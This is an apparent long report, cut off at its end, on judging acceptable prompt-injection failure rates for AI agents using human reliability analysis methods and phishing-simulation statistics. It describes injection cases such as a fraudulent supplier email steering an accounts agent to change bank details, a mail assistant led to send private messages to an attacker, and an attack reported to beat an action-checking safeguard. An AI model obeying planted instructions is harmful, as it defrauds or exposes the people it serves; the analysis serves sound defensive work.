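# Setting acceptable prompt injection failure rates for AI agents with human reliability analysis

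## Prompt injection, human error and the search for an acceptable rate

Prompt injection is a software security problem in which someone plants text in material that an AI agent reads, to make the agent act against the wishes of its user or operator. Human reliability analysis (HRA), developed in weapons factories and nuclear control rooms, is a family of methods for estimating how likely a person is to fail at a defined task under defined conditions. A company that gives an office job to an agent needs to set an acceptable rate at which strangers succeed in misleading it. The error rate of the person who used to do the job is an obvious starting point, but no established standard connects HRA to prompt injection.

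### Agents and the text that reaches them

A language model is a program that takes in text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An agent is a language model with tools attached, though the term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a working definition in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026): a system that pursues goals for a user and calls on outside tools to do it.

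An AI agent in the accounts office of a mid-sized firm might read suppliers' emails, match invoices to orders, and update suppliers' bank details. The permission to update bank details is useful because suppliers do change banks, but anyone can email the office. A fraudster posing as a supplier can write a message designed to make the agent replace the supplier's account number with the fraudster's own. If the agent complies, the next payment run sends the supplier's money to the fraudster.

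Security writers call this indirect injection because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system later processes. In direct injection, the user types the hostile text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV that a recruiter's software will score. One attempt occurs each time the agent reads an injected text, so a fraudster who sends the same email five times makes five attempts if the agent reads all five.

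Mail assistants have already failed in this way. In January 2026, the software developer Simon Willison described a case involving the assistant Superhuman AI. When a user asked it to summarise recent mail, a planted email caused it to send the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial and medical, to an attacker's web form. The company issued a fix.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

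Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a problem that engineers have largely solved. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. David C explains that the remedy is to fix in advance which part of a query is the command, so that the database engine can never execute the rest. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive the operator's instructions, the supplier's email and the agent's own notes as one stream of tokens and compute the next token from all of it. Developers label the parts and train models to give weight to the labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

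An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests why the labels are weak. The researchers put identical passages of web text under different labels (user, tool output and so on) and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they then tested it on text that read like a user's request but was labelled as outside content, it mostly classified the text as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, success rose with the measured confusion, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In the accounts office, the model may treat an email that reads like an order from the finance director as having some of the director's authority, whatever its label.

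*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proved that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and data through shared representations with no enforced separation between them. The proof does not cover the rest of the agent, which can include ordinary code that restricts the model's actions. Such code can refuse every change of bank details that lacks a confirmation by telephone, whatever an email says. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar design called CaMeL, in which a separate interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces the rules itself. These controls usually make an agent less convenient to use, and an agent barred from acting on any email would be of little use for handling email.

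### Why the question is about a rate

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Models have since become much harder to mislead. Willison described a public challenge in June 2026 in which about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to one assistant and nobody extracted the secret it held. He was impressed but still advised against any deployment where an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a cleverer attacker would fail.

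That caution looked sensible by the end of the summer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7, reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of the company's models running with auto mode, which automatically checks each action the programming agent takes. The article also said that the check does not eliminate risk. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode and reported that it worked 80% of the time.

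Anyone who deploys an agent therefore accepts some rate of failure, either knowingly, with a figure and reasons for it, or by default.

### Where human reliability analysis came from

Safety engineers have faced this choice with people for some sixty years. Course slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) trace the first HRA to Sandia National Laboratories in the 1950s, where researchers studied human error in aircraft weapons systems and later in the manufacture of nuclear weapons. Alan Swain, who worked at Sandia, presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a symposium in 1962 and published an early account in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963). *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) describes the method's later development. Swain's group spent the 1960s collecting data on human performance,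 mainly for weapons assembly. By 1975 Swain had adapted the method to power reactors for a large US safety study. After the Three Mile Island meltdown of 1979, a refined version became central to American plant regulation. Swain and a colleague published it in final form in 1983. A review in 2009 counted 39 distinct HRA methods, many of which reused parts of THERP.

These methods yield a human error probability, which is the expected number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error in one defined task. Boring gives the usual range as 1 in 100,000 up to 1, with skilled actions at around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. THERP builds its figures from small steps and the conditions in which people carry them out. Analysts feed the probability into a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment faults and human errors combine into accidents. According to the National Research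 Council's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2014), they estimate how often people omit a needed action, take a harmful one, or fail to recover (stop an accident already under way). A clerk, for example, might skip the call to the supplier, enter the fraudster's account number, or miss the mistake before the payment run.

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft of the 1983 work, judged their probabilities adequate for ranking different equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons among plants. Later users have sometimes claimed more for these figures. Estimates good enough for ranking two procedures may be far too coarse to justify failing an agent because its error rate is 1 in 900 and a clerk's is 1 in 1,000.

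Language models also help analysts carry out HRA, which is a separate activity. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *KRAIL*, used them to help estimate error probabilities for human tasks. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Claude Opus 4.1 analysed a reactor accident, and two experts found that it skipped required steps and muddled concepts from different methods. Both studies still analyse the person in the control room. Even if a model became excellent at this work, that would not show how often an email can mislead it.

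### Holding the agent to the standard of the person it replaces

The proposal is to estimate how often the accounts clerk changes bank details at a fraudster's request, and to require that the agent do so no more often.

The rule is attractive partly because the firm has already lived with the clerk's errors, and has presumably insured against some of them and built checks around others. It also allows a failure rate above zero, which matters because no agent can promise zero, and human reliability analysis has decades of practice at estimating human error rates. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adopts part of this approach. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and whom some customers will certainly mislead. The employer does not expect perfect judgement, and caps the refunds. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human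 would have in the same position and building those, but it does not use the worker's error rate.

Anthropic compared rates to test whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user" who approves the agent's actions one by one. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, swapped one permission request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. In HRA, the long run of requests would count as a performance-shaping factor, a condition that raises or lowers the probability of error.

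The result is a good argument for automating that particular check, but it is less reassuring as a safety standard. The testers let 86% of the dangerous commands through, so a safeguard that missed half of them would still have done better. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and had less to lose than a clerk responsible for real money. Most of them probably let the commands through out of habit, since nobody was trying to persuade them of anything.

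The Decoder objects to comparing prompt injection with scams, because scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas injection exploits the model's architecture. The causes do differ, but a firm can still compare the losses, as it does when it insures against both fire and theft. The difference in cause matters more when applying a failure rate to new conditions, because what makes a clerk careless on a Friday afternoon need not affect an agent, and vice versa.

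No one has yet made the comparison under adversarial attack as part of a general reliability method, either. The closest attempt is probably *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which drew twelve measures from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and applied them to 15 models. It found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, but it did not cover adversarial attacks.

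### Four tests for a defensible reference rate

A reference rate is a failure rate, such as the clerk's, against which other rates are compared. To be defensible, it needs a defined failure, a defined denominator, evidence that its predictions match observation, and a link to the harm.

It is hard to define what counts as a failure. Suppose a fraudster's email gives no orders but falsely states that the supplier has moved to a new bank. The agent updates the record, and the money is lost even though the agent followed no planted instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that separating instructions from data would not stop false data from corrupting what an agent does. Rehberger's attack raised the same difficulty. Willison agreed with a reader who argued that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website.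 For the accounts office, it is probably sensible to define failure by its outcome, which is that the agent changes a supplier's bank details without the real supplier's authority. The same definition must then apply to the clerk's failures, including whether it counts a change that a colleague catches before payment.

The choice of denominator can change a failure rate by orders of magnitude. Suppose the office receives 50,000 supplier emails a year, 400 of them ask for a change of bank details, 20 of those are fraudulent, and one fraud succeeds. The failure rate could correctly be given as 1 in 50,000 per email, 1 in 400 per request, or 1 in 20 per attempt. A firm therefore can't meaningfully compare the clerk's rate per request with the agent's rate per attempt. The denominator can also include repeats. The 720 attempts in Anthropic's evaluation were 72 scenarios, each run ten times, which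 is weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be.

Somebody then has to check the figure against actual events. This has been difficult in HRA even for human error, because serious accidents are rare, and Boring notes that analysts have often had to fill the gaps with expert judgement. For agents, test results can differ greatly from what happens in use. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human attackers reached 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks. Anthropic warns that the 7% of synthetic attacks its safeguard missed in one exercise should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic.

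A failure rate also means little without an estimate of the loss each failure would cause. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. *RFC AI Agent Security* notes that agent failures range from a badly formatted answer to a catastrophe, and that a Canadian tribunal has held an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. In the accounts office, a false change to a dormant supplier's record may cost nothing, while the same change to the largest supplier's record just before a payment run could cost more than the agent will ever save.

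### A reference rate is not a threshold

A threshold is the highest failure rate that an operator or regulator will accept for a stated use. The people who set it are accountable for that decision, whereas the reference rate is an empirical finding that better evidence can correct.

An agent's acceptable failure rate can differ from the human error rate for good reasons. If a clerk wrongly changes 1 in 1,000 records and handles 400 requests a year, the firm can expect one such error every two and a half years. A software company that sells an agent with the same error rate to 500 such firms can expect 200 errors a year, and may well want a stricter limit. A firm that telephones every supplier before paying into a new account could tolerate a looser one. The acceptable rate may also be lower than any agent can reach. In that case, as David C advises, the job may not be a good use for a language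 model. The agent can still read the invoices while a person changes the bank details.

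## How human reliability analysis arrives at an error probability

The accounts office could in principle find its clerk's error rate by counting errors. Swain and Guttmann regarded such counts as the most useful evidence, but they take a long time to collect. A clerk who handles 400 requests a year and skips the confirming telephone call three times in a thousand will skip about one call a year. After three or four years, the firm still could not tell this clerk from one who skips the call half as often.

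Nuclear plants have the same problem with much rarer events, so analysts there build an error probability out of parts. THERP is the best-known procedure for this, and *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016) describes it as the most widely used method in the field.

### Breaking the job into steps

The analyst starts by defining the failure of interest. In the clerk example, the failure is a change of bank details that goes through without anyone confirming it with the supplier. Such a change does harm only if the request was fraudulent. In a large study, the analyst may first give every failure a deliberately high probability, such as 0.5, and then analyze in detail only those that noticeably affect the overall risk.

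The next step is task analysis, which lists what the person does, in order. Boring and Gertman recommend visiting the site and walking through the job with the people who do it, because the written procedure is a poor guide to what they do. Swain and Guttmann warn beginners not to assume that people follow instructions. At one plant, management docked the pay of anyone who ignored the step-by-step instructions. Skilled technicians still only glanced at them, and much of the time the manual was open at a page about a different operation. The situation improved only after unnecessary words were cut from the instructions. Similarly, office staff may not make a telephone call just because their manual requires it.

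Suppose the analyst watches the clerk and finds four steps: open the supplier's record, look up the phone number in it, call the supplier, and enter the new account number. A colleague reviews the change before the payment run.

The analyst draws these steps as an event tree, which starts at the top of the page and forks at each step. The left branch is success, labeled with a lowercase letter, and the right branch is failure, labeled with a capital. Here, A means the clerk skips the call, and B means the colleague overlooks the omission. Path AB ends in an unconfirmed change. Path Ab ends in success, because the colleague notices the omission and makes the clerk call. This is called recovery, and the analyst draws it as a dashed line back to the success side of the tree.

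### Putting numbers on the branches

The handbook has 27 tables of nominal probabilities, which are generic rates for errors such as misreading a meter, turning a valve incorrectly or leaving out a step. For each branch, the analyst looks for the entry that fits best.

For the skipped call, 0.003 is a reasonable initial error probability. Swain and Guttmann use it as their general probability of error for a person under ordinary stress, and Boring and Gertman give 0.003 to 0.01 as THERP's range for routine, repetitive operations. An analyst who had the office manual would look for a closer match in the handbook's table of omissions in the use of written procedures.

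The colleague's figure comes from a table headed "Estimated Probabilities of a Checker's Failure to Detect Errors". The 1980 draft lists 0.1 for routine checking with a checklist or written procedure, and 0.2 for routine checking without one. The probability is 0.05 for a special, one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice, and 0.01 if the checker has to do something active, such as taking a measurement.

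Multiplying along the path gives the probability of an unconfirmed change:

0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003

That is 3 in 10,000 requests, or about one every eight years at 400 requests a year. The firm can also use the table to compare different kinds of review. The result rises to 0.0006 if the colleague works without a checklist. It falls to 0.00003 if the colleague independently telephones the supplier, which arguably counts as the active kind of check.

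Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and THERP has separate formulas for when they are not. Swain and Guttmann assume that a checker who also reads out the instructions has a 0.5 chance of missing an error, which would raise the clerk's result to 0.0015. They also lower the error probability little or not at all when people check their own work.

Swain and Guttmann knew of no case, in the type of work they studied, where a second check did more harm than good by making the first person careless, which is a common objection to adding one. With the figures above, the clerk's own error rate would have to rise tenfold, to 0.03, before the office would do better without the colleague.

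### Adjusting, adding up and stating the uncertainty

The nominal figures assume an experienced person under a comfortable amount of stress. THERP then adjusts them for stress, type of task and experience, which are performance-shaping factors. For step-by-step work, moderately high stress doubles the probability of error for an experienced person and quadruples it for a novice, whom the handbook defines as someone with less than six months in the job. Very low stress also doubles the probability, because bored people miss things. Under extreme stress, the analyst replaces the table value with 0.25, with bounds of 0.03 and 0.75.

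When the end of the month is hectic, the experienced clerk's error probability therefore rises from 0.003 to 0.006, and a new clerk's rises to 0.012. If the colleague stays calm and their error probability remains 0.1, the chance of an unconfirmed change is 0.0006 with the experienced clerk and 0.0012 with the new one.

Most tasks can fail in more than one way, so the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the failure paths. Suppose the clerk, when making the call, has a 0.001 chance of ringing the wrong supplier. This path has a probability of 0.997 × 0.001 × 0.1, or about 0.0001, which raises the total from 0.0003 to 0.0004. The analyst then varies the assumptions to see which matter most. In this example it is the colleague's 0.1 chance of missing the error, because it is a factor in both paths.

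Each nominal value comes with an error factor, which indicates how far the true value might be from the estimate. Dividing the estimate by the error factor gives the lower bound, and multiplying gives the upper bound. An estimate of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 ranges from 0.0002 to 0.005. Swain and Guttmann intended about a 10% chance that the true value falls outside their bounds. The draft's bounds for the colleague's 0.1 are uneven, at half the estimate (0.05) and five times the estimate (0.5). With those bounds, the clerk's result ranges tenfold, from 0.00015 to 0.0015, without counting any uncertainty in the 0.003.

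Choosing the wrong table entry can distort the estimate more than any of this. Boring and Gertman give the example of a concert pianist who has 3,996 keystrokes to play in the first movement of a Mozart concerto. At THERP's rate for routine operations, the pianist would strike between 12 and 40 wrong notes in every performance, which is too many for a professional. A trained musician's keystroke is a different sort of act from a control room operation, although both are routine and repetitive. An analyst could make the same mistake with a clerk or a piece of software.

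### Where the table values came from

Swain and Guttmann ranked their data sources from most to least relevant, starting with nuclear plants, then plant simulators, process industries such as chemicals, similar jobs in other industries and the military, field studies of real tasks, and laboratory experiments with artificial tasks. They remarked that the more relevant sources generally had less data. Hardly anyone had recorded error probabilities in nuclear plants. The plants reported mishaps to the regulator, but those reports left out errors that somebody had caught in time and did not record how often people had done the same task correctly. Swain and Guttmann therefore based some of their maintenance figures on errors in radar repair, and some of their calibration figures on errors in measuring parts for nuclear weapons.

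Most of the values in the tables are what the authors called derived data. Some are extrapolated from other measurements, which might be "only marginally related", and the rest are the authors' best judgement. They called this reliance on judgement regrettable but thought they had to start somewhere.

The colleague's 0.1 is an example of this mixture. Swain and Guttmann had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, only studies of factory inspectors, who caught between 30% and 90% of defects, and their own experience of weapons production. They reasoned that checking in a plant is less passive than on an assembly line and that the checker knows what to look for, so they kept the 0.1 they had used in an earlier study. They halved it for one-off checks, reasoning that an unusual request makes people pay attention, and doubled it for checks without written material.

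The reasoning is sensible, but it may underestimate the accounts office's error probability. Inspectors did worst when defects were rare, at 1% or less, and skipped calls are rarer still, at three in a thousand. In one experiment in an electronics plant, experienced inspectors who knew they were in a test found only 45% of the defects on the first pass. If the clerk's colleague caught the same share of skipped calls, the error probability would be 0.003 × 0.55, or about 0.0017, more than five times the headline figure.

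Swain and Guttmann estimated an operator's probability of error after a large loss of reactor coolant as 0.9 at five minutes, 0.1 at half an hour and 0.01 at a couple of hours. They called this curve speculative because no such severe accident had ever happened, so they had nothing to extrapolate from.

None of these figures came from an accounts office, so the clerk's error probability of 0.0003 is an informed guess. Its main advantage is that anyone who doubts it can see which number to dispute.

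### Later methods that multiply a base rate

THERP takes time and expertise, and later methods were mostly attempts to produce a figure faster. Swain published a simplified version, ASEP, in the 1980s. To compensate for doing less task analysis, ASEP uses deliberately pessimistic values, with a basic error probability of 0.03 and a 0.1 chance that recovery fails. Multiplying these gives 0.003 for the clerk, ten times the THERP figure.

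Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, date HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, to 1986. A HEART analyst picks a generic type of task, which has its own error rate, and then lists the conditions that make error more likely. Each condition has a maximum effect, the most by which it could multiply the error rate. The analyst judges what proportion of that effect is present, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the generic rate by one term for each condition:

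(effect − 1) × proportion + 1

Each condition's term ranges from 1, when the condition is absent, to its maximum multiplier, when it is fully present. Suppose the clerk's generic error rate is 0.003, a shortage of time can multiply errors by up to 11, and a lack of independent checking can multiply them by up to 3. If the analyst judges that a fifth of the time effect and half of the checking effect are present, the terms are 3 and 2, and the clerk's probability of error is 0.003 × 3 × 2, or 0.018. These proportions come from the analyst's judgement, and a different analyst who judged two-fifths of the time effect to be present would get 0.03.

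SPAR-H, which the NRC published in 2005, uses only two starting error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do) and 0.001 for action. Analysts multiply the starting probability by a number for each of eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Barely adequate time multiplies the error probability by 10, while ample time can divide it by as much as 100. If the time is inadequate, the analyst assumes that the person fails.

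Several bad conditions together can push such a product above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Suppose the clerk has to judge a request with barely adequate time (10), high complexity (5) and poor procedures (5). The factors multiply to 250, and 250 × 0.01 is 2.5. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H analysts therefore use a corrected formula, where N is the starting value and F is the product of the factors:

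P = (N × F) / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

For the clerk this is 2.5 / 3.49, or about 0.72. The correction multiplies the odds of an error rather than its probability, so the result can approach 1 but never exceed it. According to *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, the correction also reduces double counting when factors overlap, as shortage of time and stress do.

SPAR-H can give different results for the clerk under normal conditions because the analyst has to make two decisions. The analyst decides whether the clerk's job is only an action or also includes diagnosis, in which case the two starting error probabilities are added. The analyst also decides how strongly the colleague's failure depends on the clerk's. The calculations below treat the colleague's review as a diagnosis, with an error probability that starts at 0.01 and rises to about 0.15 under what SPAR-H calls moderate dependence.

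| Calculation | Clerk fails | Colleague misses it | Unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP, independent | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| ASEP | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| SPAR-H, action only, independent | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| SPAR-H, action only, moderate dependence | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.00015 |
| SPAR-H, diagnosis and action, moderate dependence | 0.011 | 0.15 | 0.0017 |

The results for one clerk on an ordinary day differ by a factor of 300. The lowest deserves little trust, since Boring and Gertman suggest that about 0.00001 is the smallest error probability anyone should believe. Under similar assumptions, the methods give fairly close results. THERP and the action-only version of SPAR-H with moderate dependence agree to within a factor of two. Adding diagnosis multiplies the SPAR-H result by 11. An analyst interested in fraud would have to include diagnosis, because a clerk who faces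 a fraudulent request has to work out that something is wrong.

IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's more recent method, treats shortage of time as a separate way to fail. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, set it out. Pc is the probability that the person fails for cognitive reasons even with enough time, and Pt is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available. Either is enough to cause failure, so the overall probability is the chance of avoiding neither or only one of them:

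P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

If the clerk's Pc is 0.003 and there is a 5% chance that the supplier will not answer the telephone before the payment run, the overall error probability is 1 − 0.997 × 0.95, or about 0.053. Nearly all of this comes from the deadline, so training the clerk would barely change it, and the obvious remedy is to hold the payment over to the next run. To improve on the old reliance on judgement, NRC staff also collected data on human error for the wider IDHEAS family through an extensive review of published studies.

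### Starting from the situation

The psychologist James Reason distinguished slips and lapses, in which people understand the situation but do the wrong thing or forget to do the right one, from mistakes, in which they misunderstand it. A skipped telephone call is a lapse. A clerk who believes a fraudster's story makes a mistake, even if they carry out every step perfectly. THERP's tables cover omitted steps and misread dials well, but they are much less help with a person who has been misled about the situation.

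In two methods from the 1990s, analysts start by assessing the situation in which a person works. In one of them, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM, 1998), they rate the general working conditions before they look at any single action. From these ratings they infer how much control the person has over the task, ranging from careful planning to near-random action. Each level of control has its own range of error probabilities.

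*A Technique for Human Error Analysis (ATHEANA)*, by Cooper, Ramey-Smith and colleagues (1996), sets out a method that assumes people behave rationally, even when their reasons turn out to be wrong. Boring and Gertman write that people who make errors have often been "primed to fail" by circumstances in which the wrong response looks right. ATHEANA's term for such circumstances is "error-forcing context", meaning a combination of plant conditions and performance-shaping factors that makes an unsafe action more likely.

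Three Mile Island is the standard example. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the indicator light in the control room did not show the valve's true position. Training had taught the operators to worry above all about having too much water in one part of the system, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Their decision made sense given their instruments and training. An analyst who looked up the probability of turning the wrong switch would have missed this error, because the operators used the switch they meant to.

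ATHEANA analysts begin by describing how a scenario normally unfolds and which unsafe actions could make it go wrong. They then search for deviations from that scenario that would make one of those actions look correct, partly by asking what would happen if an event came sooner, later, faster or more than once. They also look for points where a procedure no longer fits the situation, and for faults in supporting equipment that would hide what is happening. Finally, they estimate how likely the person is to discover the error.

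The probability of failure in a scenario is a sum over the contexts that might arise:

P(failure) = sum of P(context) × P(unsafe action in that context)

The numbers come from a panel that includes people who know the plant, such as operators and their trainers. Each expert independently gives an estimate on a common scale, where 0.5 means that failure is likely in that context, 0.1 that it is infrequent, 0.01 that it is unlikely and 0.001 that it is extremely unlikely. The experts then discuss their reasons, may revise their estimates, and settle on a consensus. This process is more structured than THERP's, but it still relies on judgement, and a forceful panel member can sway the rest.

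Applied to the clerk, the scenario is the arrival of a fraudulent request. On most days nothing about it fits, and the clerk skips the call at the usual rate of 0.003. But suppose that one fraudulent request in 20 happens to arrive when the office is expecting that very supplier to change banks, the number on file is out of date, and a manager wants the payment to go out. The panel judges that a clerk in that position is likely to fail, and says 0.5. The sum is then

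0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.003 = 0.028

The clerk's probability of failure is about nine times the ordinary 0.003, and nine-tenths of it comes from a context that occurs one time in 20. A firm would reduce it more by keeping its telephone numbers current than by telling the clerk to be more careful.

An error-forcing context is the closest HRA comes to describing deception. Like a fraud, it presents a person with false evidence and a good reason to act on it. In a power station, P(context), the first term of each product, measures how often faults and circumstances happen to line up. A fraudster tries to line them up on purpose, so the 0.05 depends on how much the fraudster knows about the office.

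A method from the power industry even puts figures on false evidence. The Electric Power Research Institute published its Cause-Based Decision Tree in 1992, for decisions without a tight deadline. It treats misleading information as one of eight ways in which a decision can go wrong, and, as Boring and Gertman reproduce it, the analyst answers up to four questions:

| What the operator has to go on | Probability of failure |
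|---|---|
| The signs are as the procedure describes them | Negligible |
| They differ, but the procedure warns that they may | 0.003 |
| No warning, but specific training in that situation | 0.01 |
| No specific training, but general training that would reveal the problem | 0.1 |
| None of these | 1.0 |

Applied to a clerk, these figures would make an error more than three hundred times as likely with no preparation as with a procedure that warns of false requests. The figures are for operators whose instruments disagree with their manuals, so the firm should not use them for fraud. Their ordering is more plausible than the numbers themselves, because people with no reason to doubt what they see will generally act on it.

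### What the methods exclude

Swain and Guttmann's handbook concerns "people who intend to do the correct thing but sometimes fail in this intent". It explicitly excludes malevolent behaviour, which they define as "deliberate behavior calculated to produce a harmful effect". The later American engineering standard that Boring and Gertman quote also makes this exclusion, defining human error as any human action, or failure to act, that exceeds some limit of acceptability, "excluding malevolent behavior".

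The tables therefore don't cover a clerk who diverts a supplier's money to a personal account. An honest clerk who is tricked into changing a supplier's bank details does make an error by Swain and Guttmann's definition, which includes acts that a person intends and wrongly believes to be correct. The definition doesn't cover the fraudster's part. But the nominal values describe people whose surroundings are at worst confusing, badly designed or broken. They were not derived from situations in which another person was trying to cause the error.

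Suppose, as before, that the office receives 20 fraudulent requests a year and that one succeeds, a rate of 0.05. The THERP calculation gives 0.0003 for each request, fraudulent or not. At that rate, a skipped and unnoticed call would let a fraud through about once in 170 years. Ordinary forgetfulness would explain less than 1% of the losses, and a firm that used 0.0003 as the probability that a fraudulent request succeeds would underestimate it by a factor of more than 160.

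The handbook has other gaps that matter outside a control room. Swain and Guttmann had not studied plant security or work with computer systems. They also described unprompted actions, which no step calls for, as the weak link in the whole method, because an analyst cannot foresee them all and can often give only a very broad range for those that come to mind. A task analysis lists the steps of a job, so it would leave out anything extra that a stranger persuades a clerk to do.

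Analysts have since adapted HRA to air traffic control, railways, offshore drilling and spaceflight, and Boring and Gertman mention cybersecurity methods sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security. For the accounts office, though, the missing figure is how often an honest person acts on a message written to deceive them. The direct way to find it is to send people such messages and count how often they act on them.

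## How often people are taken in by hostile messages

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to make people click a malicious link, open a harmful file, reveal a password or agree to a fraudulent request. Many large employers already run phishing simulations, in which they send staff harmless imitations of these messages and record who falls for them. Employees generally know that simulations take place but not when, so the emails reach them during ordinary work. The results show how honest people respond to deliberate deception, which makes them a fairer comparison for an agent under attack than the clerk's calculated error probability.

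### What large employers have found

In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Employees failed if they clicked the link. The failure rate ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the email, and works out at 12.7% across all of the roughly 148,000 emails sent.

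*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Each employee received one simulated phishing email, and 10.4% of them clicked.

The longest of the three studies, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), ran for 15 months from July 2019 at a company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The 14,733 participating employees each received eight simulated phishing emails and clicked on 5.67% of them. Two-thirds of the participants saw a warning above each email, which helps explain why this rate was about half that at the other two employers. Calculated from the published counts, the click rate was about 10% for emails without a warning and 3.5% for those with one. Staff who saw no warning therefore clicked at similar rates at all three employers, between 10% and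 13%, although each average depends on which emails the employer sent.

All these rates are per delivered email. UC San Diego Health configured its mail system to let the simulated phishing emails through, whereas real ones first have to get past the filters. A fair comparison would likewise calculate an agent's failure rate using only hostile text that reaches the agent.

Industry figures are much lower. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report gives a median click rate of 1.4% for simulated phishing by email and 2% by phone, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Easy test emails may explain part of the gap. Rozema and Davis point out that an organisation with a target of around 2% can meet it by sending emails that few people would fall for, but it then learns little about how its staff would handle a competent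 attacker.

### The lure matters more than the training

Security staff call the story in a phishing email its lure. The Phish Scale, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses two factors to rate how hard a lure is to spot. One is the number of cues that could give the email away, such as spelling mistakes or a suspicious web address. The other is premise alignment, or how well the story fits the recipient's work. The hardest lures to spot have few cues and closely fit the recipient's work.

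In Rozema and Davis's study, members of the firm's security staff used the scale to grade 19 email templates as easy, medium or hard before the emails went out. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. In HRA terms, difficulty works like a performance-shaping factor that roughly doubles the failure rate from easy emails to hard ones.

The scale captures only part of the variation. At UC San Diego Health, the most effective email drew 17 times as many clicks per recipient as the least effective. A false login alert fooled 1.9% of recipients, a false traffic ticket 18.6%, and a notice about vacation policy 30.8%. A notice about enrolling for benefits fooled only 7.6%, although its subject was related to vacation policy. Rozema and Davis also doubt that the scale will stay useful as AI removes the bad grammar and other flaws that it counts.

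Some of these differences seem to carry over between workplaces. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study of more than 13,000 simulated emails at another company, found failure rates of 12.5% for a request to sign a document and 2.9% for a sign-in alert. The equivalent emails at UC San Diego Health had rates of 9.6% and 1.9%. An analyst could perhaps build a table of nominal rates by type of lure, much as Swain and Guttmann did for valves and meters.

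Training makes little difference. Ho and colleagues found that employees trained after failing a simulation later failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who received no training. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. At the financial technology firm, 10.5% of trained and 9.8% of untrained staff clicked, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lain and colleagues found more clicks among employees whom the company sent to a voluntary training page after a failure (3,593) than in a control group of the same size (3,087). In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe.

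*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists an exception, a 2017 experiment in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility more than teaching people rules did. Still, the simple warning at Lain's company cut clicks by about two-thirds, far more than training did at any of the three employers. A firm that wants a realistic figure for its clerk should therefore look first at what the mail program displays, and then at the clerk's training.

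### Emails written for one person

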